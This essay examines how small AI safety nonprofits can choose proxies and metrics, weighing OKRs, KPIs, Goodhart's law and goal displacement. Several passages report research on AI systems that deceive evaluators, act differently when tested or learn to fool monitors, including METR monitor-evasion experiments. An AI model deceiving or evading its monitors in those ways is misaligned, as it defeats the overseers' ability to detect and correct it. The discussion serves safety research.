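# Measuring progress in a small AI safety research organisation: how to choose proxies for goals that are hard to measure

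## What a small AI safety research organisation tries to measure, and why it is hard

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including a catastrophe in which people lose control of them. AI companies, universities, governments and independent nonprofits all do this research. Most of the nonprofits are small, with between a few researchers and a few dozen, and depend on grants that the director must win again every year or two. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is at the upper end of that size range. Its staff study whether the developers of the most advanced AI systems are on track to lose control of them. METR is funded by donations and one small contract with the European AI Office. It accepts no funding from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models.

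A small AI safety research organisation wants to know whether it has made the world safer, and which of its projects contributed. It can't measure either directly, so it counts or rates something else as a proxy.

A *goal* is the result the organisation wants in the world, such as a lower risk of catastrophe from AI. A *proxy* is something observable that stands in for a goal nobody can observe directly, such as whether other researchers use the organisation's tools. A *metric* is a proxy expressed as a number or grade and recorded repeatedly, such as the number of outside teams that ran the tool this quarter. A *target* is a level of a metric that a manager or funder asks people to reach, or pays them for reaching, such as ten teams by December. The difference between a metric and a target matters because a measure tends to become less informative once people aim at it (Goodhart's law).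 The main frameworks companies have built from metrics and targets are KPIs (key performance indicators) and OKRs (objectives and key results).

Evaluators of development aid have worked on this problem for far longer than anyone in AI safety. They call both proxies and metrics "indicators". The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) cautions that an indicator is only ever approximate and needs interpretation even when assessed accurately.

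### From input to impact

The usual terms for the steps from resources to results also come from the aid sector. *Inputs* are the funds, people's time, equipment and information the organisation uses. *Outputs* are what it produces. *Outcomes* are what other people do because of the outputs, and *impact* is the difference this makes to the goal. The OECD counts unintended and harmful effects as impacts too, so a safety organisation could have a large negative impact. A *theory of change* is the organisation's stated explanation of how it expects each step to lead to the next.

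*Nailing the basics*, a guide to theories of change for charities, illustrates the chain with mosquito nets. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) provides a real example from AI safety. METR told its donors that it had published MALT, a dataset of AI behaviours that threaten the integrity of evaluations, and that the AI Security Institute, a British government body, had already used the dataset to test how reliably different automated monitors detect such behaviour.

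| Link | Mosquito nets | The MALT dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Donations, staff, nets | Donations, researchers' time, access to AI models |
| Output | Households have nets | The published dataset |
| Outcome | People sleep under the nets, and fewer catch malaria | A government institute tests monitors on the dataset |
| Impact | Fewer people die | A monitor catches a dangerous AI system that would otherwise have gone unnoticed |

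A surveyor can check every row for the nets by visiting households and clinics. The dataset can be checked only as far as the third row. Somebody has used it, but nobody can yet report that it improved a monitor, or that such an improvement prevented any harm.

People often confuse the rows. INTRAC's *Outputs outcomes and impact* (2024) describes two common confusions. The first is between activities and outputs. Digging a well is an activity, and the well is the output. The second, between outputs and outcomes, is harder to settle because definitions of an output conflict. Some cover only deliverables, while the OECD's also includes changes in people's knowledge or skills. The narrower definition is safer for a research group, because the group controls what it produces but not what others do with it.

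Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, gives an example from AI policy in *AI governance work needs much better monitoring*. A project reported to one of his clients that it had succeeded because it had made 20 policy recommendations. When pressed, it said that only four had been implemented, even partially. That might be a very good result, but it was not the one the project had reported.

Moving one row down does not solve the problem either. A comment under Lewars's post describes an organisation that placed people in government and reported as a success that one of them had written a memo to the National Security Council about a decision on AI safety. About a week earlier, the administration had ignored the memo and done the opposite of what it recommended.

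### Three uses of a measure

An organisation needs to know what a proxy is for before it can choose the best one. A small research group has three main uses for a proxy: steering research (deciding which projects to continue and finding out why a method fails), motivating staff, and accounting to funders for their money.

Robert Behn, a scholar of public management at Harvard, splits these more finely in *Why Measure Performance?* (2003). He lists eight purposes (evaluate, control, budget, motivate, promote, celebrate, learn, improve) and argues that a measure well suited to one "may be completely useless for another". To motivate people, a manager needs almost real-time data on outputs, compared with a production target. To evaluate, the manager needs data on outcomes and inputs, and some estimate of what outside factors contributed. To promote the agency, the manager needs measures of performance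 that the public easily understands and cares about. To learn, the manager needs data disaggregated enough to reveal departures from the expected.

A metric can help motivate researchers, inform funders or guide research decisions, but not necessarily all three. Counting the experiments completed each week could keep people motivated, since everyone sees by Friday how the week went. However, a funder learns almost nothing from the count, and a director who used it to choose projects would favour short experiments over important ones. Adoption of a method by a major AI developer is close to what a funder wants to hear about, but the news may come two years after the work, too late to redirect the project or motivate anyone during it. A log of failed experiments, with the suspected reason for each failure, is probably the best of the three for guiding research decisions, but it would be an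 absurd target and uncomfortable to include in a grant application.

Behn wrote about American public agencies and argued from cases and other scholars' work, without testing his scheme on data. The core of the scheme should still apply to a small research organisation, because it depends on what each user has to decide and very little on anything specific to government. He also warns that almost any performance measure can and will be used to evaluate the agency, whatever the measure's original purpose. This is a problem for a grant-funded group, because researchers who expect a funder to read the failure log will write it differently.

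Funders often have little evidence to judge by. Lewars cites a finding by the think tank Future Matters that 13 of 22 major donors who earn to give, including four of the six who worked at leading AI companies, could not tell whether AI governance work achieves anything. He thinks a grantee can set up and score a handful of indicators in about half a day a year. A commenter with experience inside an organisation replied that it usually takes longer for a single funder, and far longer when several funders each negotiate their own set.

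### Why the goal is hard to observe

Progress is hard to measure partly because the evidence can take years to arrive. Researchers may not learn how useful a method for detecting deception in AI systems is until much more capable systems exist, but they have to choose their next project now. Waiting for the evidence is a poor option because, as METR puts it, "events could unfold too quickly for people to respond once danger is obvious".

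Evaluators also need to estimate the *counterfactual*, what would have happened without the organisation's work. They can use a control group when there are many villages and only some of them receive nets, but a single AI safety nonprofit offers no such comparison. The counterfactual also becomes harder to estimate further along the chain from outputs to outcomes. The Evaluation Cooperation Group, which brings together the evaluators of the development banks, observes in *A Note on "Impact" and "Impact Evaluation" in the Public Sector GPS* that close to the outputs the counterfactual is nearly the same as the situation before the project, so a simple before-and-after comparison is enough. For higher-level outcomes, outside influences matter more and the right comparison becomes hard to determine. For example, the MALT dataset did not exist before METR built it, so a before-and-after comparison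 works for that output. Evaluators can only guess whether the AI Security Institute would otherwise have tested its monitors on some other material.

An exchange under *The AI people have been right a lot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how easily a proxy can replace this question. One commenter asked whether AI companies had commercial reasons to do the safety work anyway, which would mean the safety movement might have changed little. Another offered possible evidence by comparing citation counts for recent papers with a rating of the companies' safety, but admitted that the counts came from a crude search. Even perfect citation counts would not answer the question, because they don't show what would have happened without the movement.

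Assigning credit is a related difficulty, because several groups usually work on the same issue. Lewars, citing Future Matters, adds that publicly claiming credit for policy work can damage the relationships an organisation most depends on. The OECD uses the more modest term *contribution* for the part an intervention plays alongside others in producing a result. Contribution is often the most that a small group can honestly claim.

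Success here also means that a catastrophe does not happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an organisation's work reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent, which would be an extraordinary achievement for a dozen people. An observer who starts at even odds on whether the work has this effect, and then sees the dangerous period pass without a catastrophe, should by Bayes' rule be only 50.03 per cent confident that it does. If the effect in question were a halving of the risk, to 5 per cent, the figure would still be only 51.4 per cent. Malaria charities don't have this problem because infections are frequent enough to measure a rate, which is impossible for a catastrophe that can happen at most once.

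Finally, a few results may account for most of the value. Lewars tells donors that one success in eight can be enough, provided both sides knew the odds from the start. If those odds held for research, a group that finished four independent projects a year would have no successes in 59 per cent of years. A group half as good, with a one in sixteen chance per project, would have none in 77 per cent of years. A year without a success is therefore weak evidence about which kind of group a funder is looking at, and small groups finish too few projects for their average success rate to become clear quickly.

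### Karnofsky's four reasons

All of this would apply to a charity working on any rare disaster. AI is also hard to measure because an AI system may behave differently when it knows or detects that it is being tested. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, set out the problem in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), where he compares AI safety with car safety. Engineers crash test cars, the results give a good if imperfect idea of what happens in a real crash, and the worst case tends to be a handful of accidents and a recall. He gives four reasons why AI safety may not work like that.

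He calls the first the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who looked clean for years while running a sophisticated doping operation. If researchers change how they train a model and then catch it deceiving them less often, the model may have become more honest, but it may also have become better at deceiving them or at judging when it would get caught. The measurement is the same in each case. METR has since reported a small-scale version of this problem, in which a model with 8 billion parameters can learn to fool a monitor built on the much larger GPT-4o when trained directly against it.

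In the King Lear problem, Lear divides his kingdom according to what his daughters tell him while he still rules, and learns what they think of him only after he gives up power. Developers also test AI systems while they can still modify them or shut them down, but they need to know how the systems will act if they ever get an opportunity to take control. Karnofsky sees no clear way to test this.

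He used "the lab mice problem" to mean that the AI systems of the time were too weak to show the behaviour that worried him, so studying them was like trying to learn human medicine from mice alone. Of his reasons, this one is now the most out of date, as he expected. By late 2025 METR was running experiments in which models solved doctoral-level science problems while trying to convince a monitor that they were working in a different field. Monitors that could read the models' written reasoning were highly effective, largely because that reasoning nearly always included the plan for evading the monitor. The experimenters had told the models to deceive the monitor, so the results measure the ability to deceive more than any inclination to do so.

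The fourth, the first contact problem, is that AI systems may become so much more capable than humans that methods that worked on weaker systems fail without anyone noticing. Karnofsky argues this from analogy and the lack of any precedent, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle the point in advance.

For these reasons, an excellent outcome can still leave an organisation's impact in doubt. Even if a developer adopts the organisation's method and the developer's next model passes every test, the organisation will not know whether the model is safe.

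Lewars would object that difficulty is a convenient excuse. He grants that measuring impact is hard, but says monitoring progress is routine: you ask a group what it plans to do and how likely it is to succeed, then check whether it did. That seems right, but his example is a climate advocacy group whose aims included getting named bills through the House and the Senate, where anyone can look up the vote. Research on deceptive AI has no equivalent of a vote, so somebody has to decide what will count as success.

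### An imaginary organisation

Consider a hypothetical nonprofit with five researchers and a yearly budget of $1.5 million, or $300,000 per researcher including salaries, computing and rent. It works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model rather than what the model outputs. Karnofsky names interpretability as one possible answer to the Lance Armstrong problem. The nonprofit's goal is to detect whether a model conceals an aim.

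The inputs are the money and the five people's time. The outputs would be detection methods, code and papers. An outcome would be that a developer runs the detector on a new model before release and holds the model back because of the results. The impact would be keeping a model with a concealed aim from reaching millions of users.

The researchers can partly test the detector by building their own test cases. They train a model to pursue a hidden aim, give it to a colleague who does not know the aim, and see whether the detector finds it. The share of planted aims that the detector finds is a natural metric because it is quick to compute and easy to explain to a funder. But it is a proxy, because the researchers know the right answer only in models where they planted the aim themselves. If the detector finds nothing in a developer's real model, there may be nothing to find, or the model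 may hide its aim in a way unlike any of the planted cases.

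## How OKRs and KPIs work, and how research organisations use them

To use a measure such as the share of planted aims that a detector finds, an organisation has to decide how often to check it and what level to aim for. Companies usually make these decisions using KPIs, OKRs or both, and some nonprofits have copied this practice.

### From Drucker to Google

OKRs grew out of management by objectives, a system that the management writer Peter Drucker proposed in *The Practice of Management* (1954). According to *Objectives and Key Results in Software Teams* (Butler, Zimmermann and Bird, 2023), the dominant management style until then was that of Frederick Taylor and Henry Ford, who treated workers much like machines. Drucker based his system on respect and trust instead.

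Companies did not always use it that way. Senior managers would set goals without involving the people who had to meet them, then forget the goals or reduce them to numbers that motivated nobody. Andy Grove, who saw the system in use at the chip maker Intel, changed it. He paired almost every objective with key results, reviewed them every quarter, shared them across the company and often set them higher than people expected to reach. Grove built his version on two questions: where do I want to go, and how will I pace myself to see if I am getting there? The objective answers the first question, and the key results are the milestones used to answer the second.

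John Doerr joined Intel in 1975, learned the system as a manager there and nicknamed it OKR. He later became an early investor in Google and introduced OKRs to its leaders in early 2000, according to Google's *Set goals with OKRs*. His *Measure What Matters* (2018) is one of the two books that academic studies of OKRs cite most often.

The reported results for Drucker's management by objectives are more impressive than those for its successor, OKRs. Butler and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Robert Rodgers and John Hunter (1991), which found productivity gains of 56 per cent where commitment to management by objectives was high. Strategic Management Insight's *Objectives and Key Results (OKR)* gives the gain where commitment was low as only 6 per cent. The gap suggests that much of the effect comes from the managers, because managers who commit to a goal system may also pay closer attention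 to the work in other ways.

### KPIs and key results

A KPI is a measure that an organisation watches continuously to see whether it is performing well. A key result is a change that the organisation wants to bring about by a certain date. *Focusing on what matters* (Glade, 2025), a workshop for nonprofits, gives the example of a charity that hands out mosquito nets. The number of nets it distributes each year is a KPI, and distributing 40 per cent more nets this year is a key result under the objective of saving more lives.

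The Wikimedia Foundation (2015), the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, included both kinds of measure in one quarterly report. On one page it listed 80,900 active editors a month, 18.5 billion page views a month and 99.99 per cent uptime for the main page of the English Wikipedia. Most of these figures had no target beside them, only a comparison with the previous quarter or year. The rest of the report covered the goals each team had set itself for that quarter.

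The same metric can be both a KPI and a key result. The imaginary interpretability nonprofit might track its detector's false alarm rate as a KPI to notice if it gets worse, then make it a key result for one quarter because a developer has complained. Glade warns against using KPIs where value is hard to capture or the sample is too small. That warning applies to much of what five safety researchers do, but not to their detector's false alarm rate or their remaining months of funding.

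### One cycle, step by step

The cycle usually lasts a quarter and starts with the objective. Butler and colleagues describe it as one sentence that begins with a verb and gives a reason. They recommend one to three objectives per quarter, while Google prefers three to five. Google advises against phrases such as "keep hiring", which set no new goal, and wants an observer to be able to tell whether the team has achieved the objective. The imaginary nonprofit might write: "Show that our detector catches concealed aims in real models, so that developers can rely on it before release."

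Each objective then gets two to four key results, typically in the form "raise this measure from x to y". Google recommends that key results describe outcomes rather than activities, with evidence that anyone can find. For example, it suggests replacing "assess customer service satisfaction" with publishing the satisfaction levels by 7 March. In the aid evaluators' terms, a published figure is an output rather than an outcome, so a research group could follow Google's advice and still end up counting papers.

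Key results should also be hard to reach. Christina Wodtke, the author of a popular guide to OKRs, recommends in O'Reilly's *An Extremely Short History of OKRs* that a team set targets it has a 50 per cent chance of reaching. She also pairs competing measures. Her search engineers have to make results both relevant and fast, because if only one of these were measured, they could improve it at the expense of the other.

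The team meets during the quarter to see which key results are at risk and adjust its plans. In Butler and colleagues' version, it meets monthly. Google encourages teams to abandon objectives they clearly won't achieve.

At the end of the quarter, the team grades each key result from 0 to 1. A team that planned six features and launched three gets 0.5. A yes-or-no result, such as whether a campaign launched, gets 1 or 0. The objective's grade is a rough average of these, sometimes with extra weight on one key result. Google aims for an average of 0.6 to 0.7. Anyone who regularly scores 1.0 has set easy targets, and teams can use a low score to plan the next quarter. In O'Reilly's *Improve Weekly Status Emails with OKRs*, Wodtke offers start-ups and small teams a simpler system in which people rate their confidence of reaching each key result instead of grading it.

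Google publishes the grades internally. At a company-wide meeting each quarter, the person responsible for each OKR explains its grade and what will change. This openness depends on people not fearing their grades, so Google says that OKRs are "not synonymous with performance evaluation". The GitHub page *Objectives and key results* quotes Grove as writing that the system "is not a legal document upon which to base a performance review". If pay depended on the grade, a sensible employee would set only goals they were certain to meet.

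### A quarter that scores 0.70

Suppose the interpretability nonprofit chooses three key results for its objective: submit two papers, raise the share of planted aims that the detector finds from 60 to 80 per cent, and learn whether the detector works on naturally occurring cases. The group plans to test ten such cases, each a model that acquired a concealed aim in training without anyone planting it, and in which other researchers have since confirmed the aim.

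By the end of June the group has submitted both papers, which scores 1.0. The detector now finds 78 per cent of planted aims, which is 18 points of the planned 20-point improvement and scores 0.9. Naturally occurring cases were hard to find, and the group tested only two, which scores 0.2. The mean is 0.70, the score Google hopes to see.

It is also a bad quarter, because the group has improved its detector on models it tampered with itself but doesn't know whether the detector works on any others. The two tests provide almost no evidence on this. Even if the detector caught the hidden aim both times, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true detection rate would extend down to 16 per cent.

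A very different quarter could have produced the same grade.

| Key result | What happened | What might have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Submit two papers | Two submitted: 1.0 | One submitted: 0.5 |
| Raise planted aims found from 60% to 80% | 78%: 0.9 | 72%: 0.6 |
| Test ten naturally occurring cases | Two tested: 0.2 | Ten tested: 1.0 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Most directors would much prefer the column on the right. Weighting the key results helps: if the naturally occurring cases counted for 60 per cent of the grade and the other key results for 20 per cent each, the actual quarter would score 0.50 and the alternative 0.82. But somebody has to choose the weights, ideally before the quarter starts, and choosing them takes most of the judgement that averaging seemed to make unnecessary.

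Advocates of OKRs would say that the group misread its grade. According to *Grading OKRs*, a guide from Doerr's organisation What Matters, the average grade across ambitious OKRs measures an organisation's willingness to set ambitious targets, and grades mean little without self-assessment and reflection. On this reading, 0.70 means that the group's targets were about as hard as they should be, and doesn't measure progress towards safer AI. That is a fair defence of the method, but a director who reports "0.70, in the ideal range" to funders will give the impression that it does measure progress.

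Google advises teams to rewrite any OKR that could score 1.0 without directly benefiting the organisation. The target of submitting two papers also fails this test, because reviewers might reject both. The obvious alternative is to count papers that are accepted or that other researchers build on, but the organisation probably wouldn't know either number by the end of June.

### What OKRs take for granted

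OKRs suit a team that knows how to achieve its objective, learns within the quarter whether its approach worked, and controls the result. Researchers often have none of these advantages.

The software company GitLab makes the causal assumption explicit in its *Overview of Objectives and Key Results (OKRs)*, which tells staff that if they achieve all the key results, the objective "must also be achieved". This standard is hard to meet even in software. In *Using Objectives and Key Results (OKRs) and Slack*, Stray, Moe and colleagues describe a team whose objective was a service that is "usable, robust, and easy to maintain". Two of its key results were to get new code into production in under 15 minutes and to automate seven processes. The team could have achieved both and still had a service that users found hard to use.

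The problem is harder for the interpretability group, because the causal link is what it is researching. It does not yet know whether a detector that is good at finding planted aims will also find natural ones. PostHog's *Objectives and key results*, from another software company's handbook, offers a looser rule that fits research better. It treats key results as signs that a team is on its way to its objective, and accepts that the team may miss all of them and still get there. The reverse is more worrying for a safety group, which may reach all its key results and be no closer to its objective.

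PostHog also tells its teams to "focus on things with short feedback cycles". That is reasonable for a company that can release a feature and see within days who uses it, but a safety group that followed this advice would never work on anything whose value depends on more capable future systems. Even short software tasks can fail to show weekly progress. A member of one of the teams in Stray and colleagues' study complained that a key result typically stayed at 0 per cent for weeks, then jumped to 100 when the tasks behind it were finished. The teams found the lack of visible progress demotivating. A research project can stay at 0 per cent for much longer, and may end there.

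The assumption about control conflicts with the advice to measure outcomes. PostHog wants everyone to be able to control their goals, and Wodtke similarly writes in O'Reilly's *Introduction to OKRs* that a team must be able to achieve its objective independently. Outcomes depend on other people. The imaginary researchers can publish their detector but can't make a developer use it, so they will rarely find a key result that is both within their control and close to their goal.

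Research also turns up things nobody planned for. Grove foresaw this difficulty, calling it "petty and unprofessional" for a subordinate to pass up an emerging opportunity because it was not among the objectives. Glade goes further and tells nonprofits that OKRs are probably the wrong tool in highly unpredictable environments without clear goals, such as start-ups. Wodtke, by contrast, recommends her confidence ratings to start-ups in particular. They disagree partly about what counts as a clear goal. A young company that knows what it wants but not how to get there could use OKRs to test one route at a time, while one that doesn't yet know what it wants would be inventing objectives just because OKRs require them.

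### What advocates reply

One answer to these problems is that a group doesn't have to reach an ambitious objective. It can set a key result that depends partly on a developer's decision, score 0.3 and discuss why, without treating the score as a failure. I expect this to work inside a small group whose members trust each other, but to work badly once a funder sees the score.

Advocates also suggest milestones. If a research question will take two years to answer, the group can ask what has to be true by June to finish on time, such as having permission to test ten suitable models. Milestones deal fairly well with slow feedback, but they help less when the group is unsure what will bring about its goal, since it can meet every milestone without getting closer to that goal.

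For research, the most promising response is to make the key result answering a question. The interpretability group could commit to establishing by June whether its detector finds at least half of ten naturally occurring cases, and score itself 1.0 for a well-supported answer, whether yes or no. That removes the incentive to avoid tests that might go badly. Google's samples include a similar key result, to launch three experiments to learn what drives revenue growth. As written, though, a team earns full marks for launching the experiments even if it learns nothing.

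Wikimedia's current plans include several such questions, and show how easily they turn back into counts. *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan* (Datta, 2026), published in Wikipedia's community newspaper, *The Signpost*, summarises the foundation's product and technology OKRs. One aim is to have, by the end of the year, a reliable way to tell whether the foundation's work brings in more readers. This is a goal of finding something out, because success means that staff can answer a question they can't answer now. Another aim is to find out whether people want to write articles for Abstract Wikipedia, a new sister project. By Datta's account, the foundation will judge success by whether the articles have more sentences and more elements to build sentences with. Longer articles are weak evidence of what people want, and a clear finding that nobody wants the project would presumably count as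 a failure.

### Nonprofits that publish their goals

The Wikimedia Foundation's 2015 report is the fullest public example of a nonprofit scoring a whole quarter. The foundation used a method close to OKRs, though it called the items goals and objectives. Thirty-two teams set 130 objectives for January to March, about four each, and the foundation marked each one as a success or a miss. It reported 52 per cent successes and 48 per cent misses, or 67 and 63 objectives according to The Signpost (2015). Terry Gilbey, the new chief operating officer, wrote in the foreword that about 75 per cent should succeed once such a process is mature, and that organisations meeting all their goals are usually not setting aggressive ones.

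The foundation counted a goal as missed if it was not delivered as planned, even if the foundation had deliberately revised or abandoned it because priorities changed. The misses therefore included both failures and deliberate choices. The personnel team got its pay structure approved a day late. The communications team had to cancel the executive director's trip to South Africa for lack of planning, and it postponed two reports after reconsidering how important they were. Postponing the reports may have been a good decision. A research group that used the same rule would record a failure every time it stopped an unpromising project.

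Some of the successes are just as hard to interpret. The evaluation team aimed to collect data from 35 programme leaders on 58 projects and got it from 49 leaders on 222. The fundraisers had a target of $3 million and raised $9.9 million. By Gilbey's own reasoning, those targets were far too low, yet tripling a target counted the same as barely meeting it.

The short explanations next to the counts are more useful. The finance team found that purchasing software had caused a delay because it could not handle approvals by department and value, and decided to check key requirements twice in future. The lawyers had published a transparency report three weeks late and decided to simplify similar recurring commitments. The teams did not need a percentage to learn either lesson, but having to mark each goal red or green probably made them write the lessons down.

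Wikimedia kept the practice and expanded it. The Wikimedia Foundation posted draft OKRs for 2024–25 publicly while it was still planning the year, and the 2026–27 set includes halving the time engineers spend fighting automated scrapers and persuading at least four companies to feature Wikimedia content with proper attribution. Other charities use OKRs mainly in their technical teams. Comic Relief's *OKRs* explains that the British charity's engineers set them every quarter except the first, when the fundraising campaign already gives them well-defined goals. At Akvo, a nonprofit that builds data tools for development work, the technical team sets yearly objectives and quarterly key results, and a single person is accountable for each, according to Akvo's *Objective & Key Results*.

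Within effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and funds much of AI safety, the best-documented user of OKRs is the Fish Welfare Initiative, a charity that works to improve conditions on fish farms. In one published scoresheet, it gave itself 100 per cent for guiding farmers in implementing a welfare standard, 50 per cent for research and development, and 53 per cent for improving the lives of many fish. Its overall score was 61 per cent, just inside Google's preferred range. This is uncomfortably close to the imaginary quarter above, since the charity did everything it had planned with the farmers but achieved only about half of what it had planned for the fish.

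To its credit, the Fish Welfare Initiative listed among its main challenges of 2023 that it had missed one of its most important OKRs, on the number of fish whose lives it improved. In a separate strategy update, the charity announced that its researchers would look beyond the existing farmer programme for interventions with more impact, and it used its OKRs to commit to particular studies for the following year. Glade considers the charity a model because it tests the uncertain links in its theory of change on a small scale before expanding. OKRs seem to have been useful here mainly for scheduling those tests.

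AI safety organisations have published very little of this kind, though some may use OKRs privately. The nearest case is a grant document from the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning and had close ties to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations. In *Metrics and Milestones*, the centre listed milestones that it said it had chosen in consultation with MIRI staff. It would aim to hit all of them and expected to hit 80 per cent. It also told the funder that the milestones were important but would not be immediate priorities without the grant, when it would mostly be expanding its workshops instead. Organisations rarely say so openly that a funder's milestones can change what they do, in this case perhaps for the better.

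Accounts from organisations that gave up OKRs are also rare, but Julien Danjou, a co-founder of the software company Mergify, gives one in *The problem with OKRs isn't OKRs*. He writes that OKRs helped with marketing, where the company could measure things like lead generation and reflect on them quarterly. The engineers saw no value in spending hours fine-tuning quarterly goals that would not guide their daily work. Mergify moved to planning by project because the OKR format had become "more effort than it was worth". A research group's work is more like the engineers' than the marketers'.

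### How good is the evidence?

The academic evidence on OKRs is thin. *Surveying the Academic Literature on the Use of OKR* (Silva and Santos, 2024) searched eight digital libraries, followed up citations, and ended with 47 studies, only seven of them from 2019 or earlier. Twelve mentioned OKRs only in passing or as a starting point, and nine cited no source on OKRs. Of the 19 that gave a reason for adopting OKRs, 11 pointed to their popularity in industry, often with Google or Intel as the example. The disadvantages all come from one opinion article. One of them, that OKRs cost too much for small businesses, is important for a small nonprofit. The study that contributed the largest number of best practices was also an opinion piece.

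The largest of the detailed studies is by Butler and colleagues, who interviewed 47 people in and around one organisation within a large software company, then surveyed the organisation's roughly 4,000 engineers and program managers. They received 512 responses, a rate of about 13 per cent. The most common difficulty by far was writing OKRs. Almost one respondent in five said they were not at all effective at setting goals, and more than half of the managers said they were not very effective at turning their superiors' OKRs into goals for their own teams. The organisation used 12 tools to track OKRs, and 76 per cent of respondents did not know how to find other teams' goals. One respondent wanted measurable goals that "won't promote behavior only to make number nice", and gave the example of engineers splitting their work into many tiny contributions.

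The survey also has encouraging results. Butler and colleagues scored each respondent's team from 0 to 6 on how effectively it defined, measured, communicated, reported, reviewed and adjusted its goals. Respondents whose teams scored higher also tended to report a unified mission, a team that valued creativity, the use of experiments to make decisions, and happiness at the company. But the same people rated both their goal setting and their working lives, so the correlation could arise just because cheerful people rate both highly. Butler and colleagues didn't compare teams that used OKRs with similar teams that didn't, or check whether the software got better. They worked for Microsoft, which had bought a maker of OKR software in 2021 and sold the product. They caution that the results may not carry over to a company of 20 developers.

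Stray and colleagues studied two software teams at a Norwegian agency that were closer in size to a research nonprofit. They observed 21 of the teams' online meetings during the pandemic and interviewed all 17 members. Both teams disliked the quarterly OKR workshops at first and found it hard to put numbers on their objectives. One member said, "it is hard to create good, measurable key results which make sense". Things had improved after a year, partly because one team stopped following the rules strictly. Its members thought about what they wanted before the meeting, voted on the options and reviewed the key results every week. The agency had given the teams trained facilitators, which a small nonprofit would not have.

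The other studies consist mostly of interviews with people whose organisations had already adopted OKRs. *Do objectives and key results solve organizational performance measurement issues?* (2023) draws on 204 staff at 26 Thai organisations, who thought that OKRs aligned measures with strategy and reduced the problem of badly set targets. Some of them saw no difference in whether employees accepted their indicators. Zasa and Buganza (2022), in *Developing a shared vision*, interviewed professionals in nine organisations about how OKRs help independent teams stay aligned. In *Objectives and Key Results in Large-Scale Agile Organizations*, a 2025 case study of a financial technology firm, employees had trouble both setting goals and fitting OKRs to their tasks. The most favourable figure is from the *2022 OKR Impact Report* by Mooncamp, which sells OKR software. In that survey, 83 per cent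 of decision makers agreed that OKRs had a positive impact, but those who had chosen the system were unlikely to judge it a mistake.

None of these studies took place in a research laboratory, and none randomly assigned teams to use OKRs or compared what the teams achieved with a comparison group. They therefore can't show whether OKRs make a company more successful, let alone whether OKRs would help five people do better safety research. Their most consistent finding is that people struggle to write good key results, even for ordinary software work.

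Among the benefits reported in the literature, Silva and Santos most often found better alignment and transparency. These matter most where thousands of engineers can't find out what the next team is doing. Five researchers who share an office already have much of both. They might instead gain from discussing their goals and agreeing on how to measure them, which Stray and colleagues noticed in passing that teams had to do when working on OKRs. A small group could have that conversation once a quarter without grading the results.

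## Theory: why easily measured work crowds out important work

A group can lose sight of its goal even after it stops grading its results. Sociologists described how this happens before OKRs existed, and their explanation does not depend on numbers.

### Goal displacement

The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of *goal displacement*, in which the means an organisation adopted to serve its goal take the goal's place. Merton (1957) argues in *Social Theory and Social Structure* that a large office can work only if its officials behave reliably, so it teaches them devotion to its rules. It teaches more devotion than it needs, much as an engineer makes a bridge stronger than the expected load requires. The officials come to value the rules for their own sake and apply them even in cases that nobody foresaw when the rules were written. In those cases, the habits that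 usually make the office efficient make it inefficient.

Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen wanted American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. Officials ruled that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he went with an American expedition, on an American-flagged ship, to a base on land Americans had explored and occupied. Nobody cheated or gained anything. Merton's earlier *Social Structure and Anomie* describes the general pattern, in which activities that people first took up as means become ends in themselves.

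Something similar could happen to the imaginary interpretability nonprofit. Suppose the director sensibly asks that every project end in a paper, because writing forces researchers to check their work. A few years later, the researchers choose projects that will fit into a paper and regard a project without one as wasted, even if it saved the group from spending two years on a detector that could not work. Merton thought that people inside an organisation seldom fully notice such a change, because they have become attached to the rules. Later experiments on surrogation test whether individuals make the same mistake with numbers.

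### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. The British authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971, and the economist Charles Goodhart described the experience as "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). Several countries had set targets for monetary measures that had predicted the economy well. The oil shock and other disturbances of 1973 and 1974 were bound to make some of these measures less predictive. But Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the authorities had chosen as targets, according to an account reposted on a blog as *goodharts law* (2018).

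At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Charles Goodhart proposed that any pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" when someone relies on it for control. He meant it as a humorous aside. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularised the broader, now better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how to evaluate social programmes, reached a similar conclusion independently and, according to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), slightly earlier. Campbell's law is that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell illustrated both effects with police departments under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes. Officers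 could corrupt the figure by not recording a complaint until they had solved it. A burglar could also get a lighter sentence by confessing to other burglaries, perhaps including some he had not committed, which corrupted the justice system.

Goodhart's original statement is narrower and concerns a relationship that stops holding once somebody relies on it for control. This can happen without dishonesty or harm to the thing measured. Campbell's law requires people with a stake in the number, and it covers damage to their work as well as to the number. In the interpretability group, Goodhart's law would apply if the share of planted aims that the detector finds no longer predicted how well it does on real models, and Campbell's law would apply if the researchers began planting aims that are easy to find.

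### Four ways a proxy fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that the law's popular wording does not distinguish. In the paper, a failure occurs when optimising a proxy makes its statistical relationship with the goal collapse. Scott Garrabrant listed the mechanisms at MIRI and, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2018), David Manheim then helped him turn the list into a paper.

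*Regressional* failure occurs because anyone who selects for an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates will rarely be the best players. Similarly, a research director who funds the project with the most impressive pilot study will tend to choose one that was lucky in its pilot. Every imperfect proxy has this problem.

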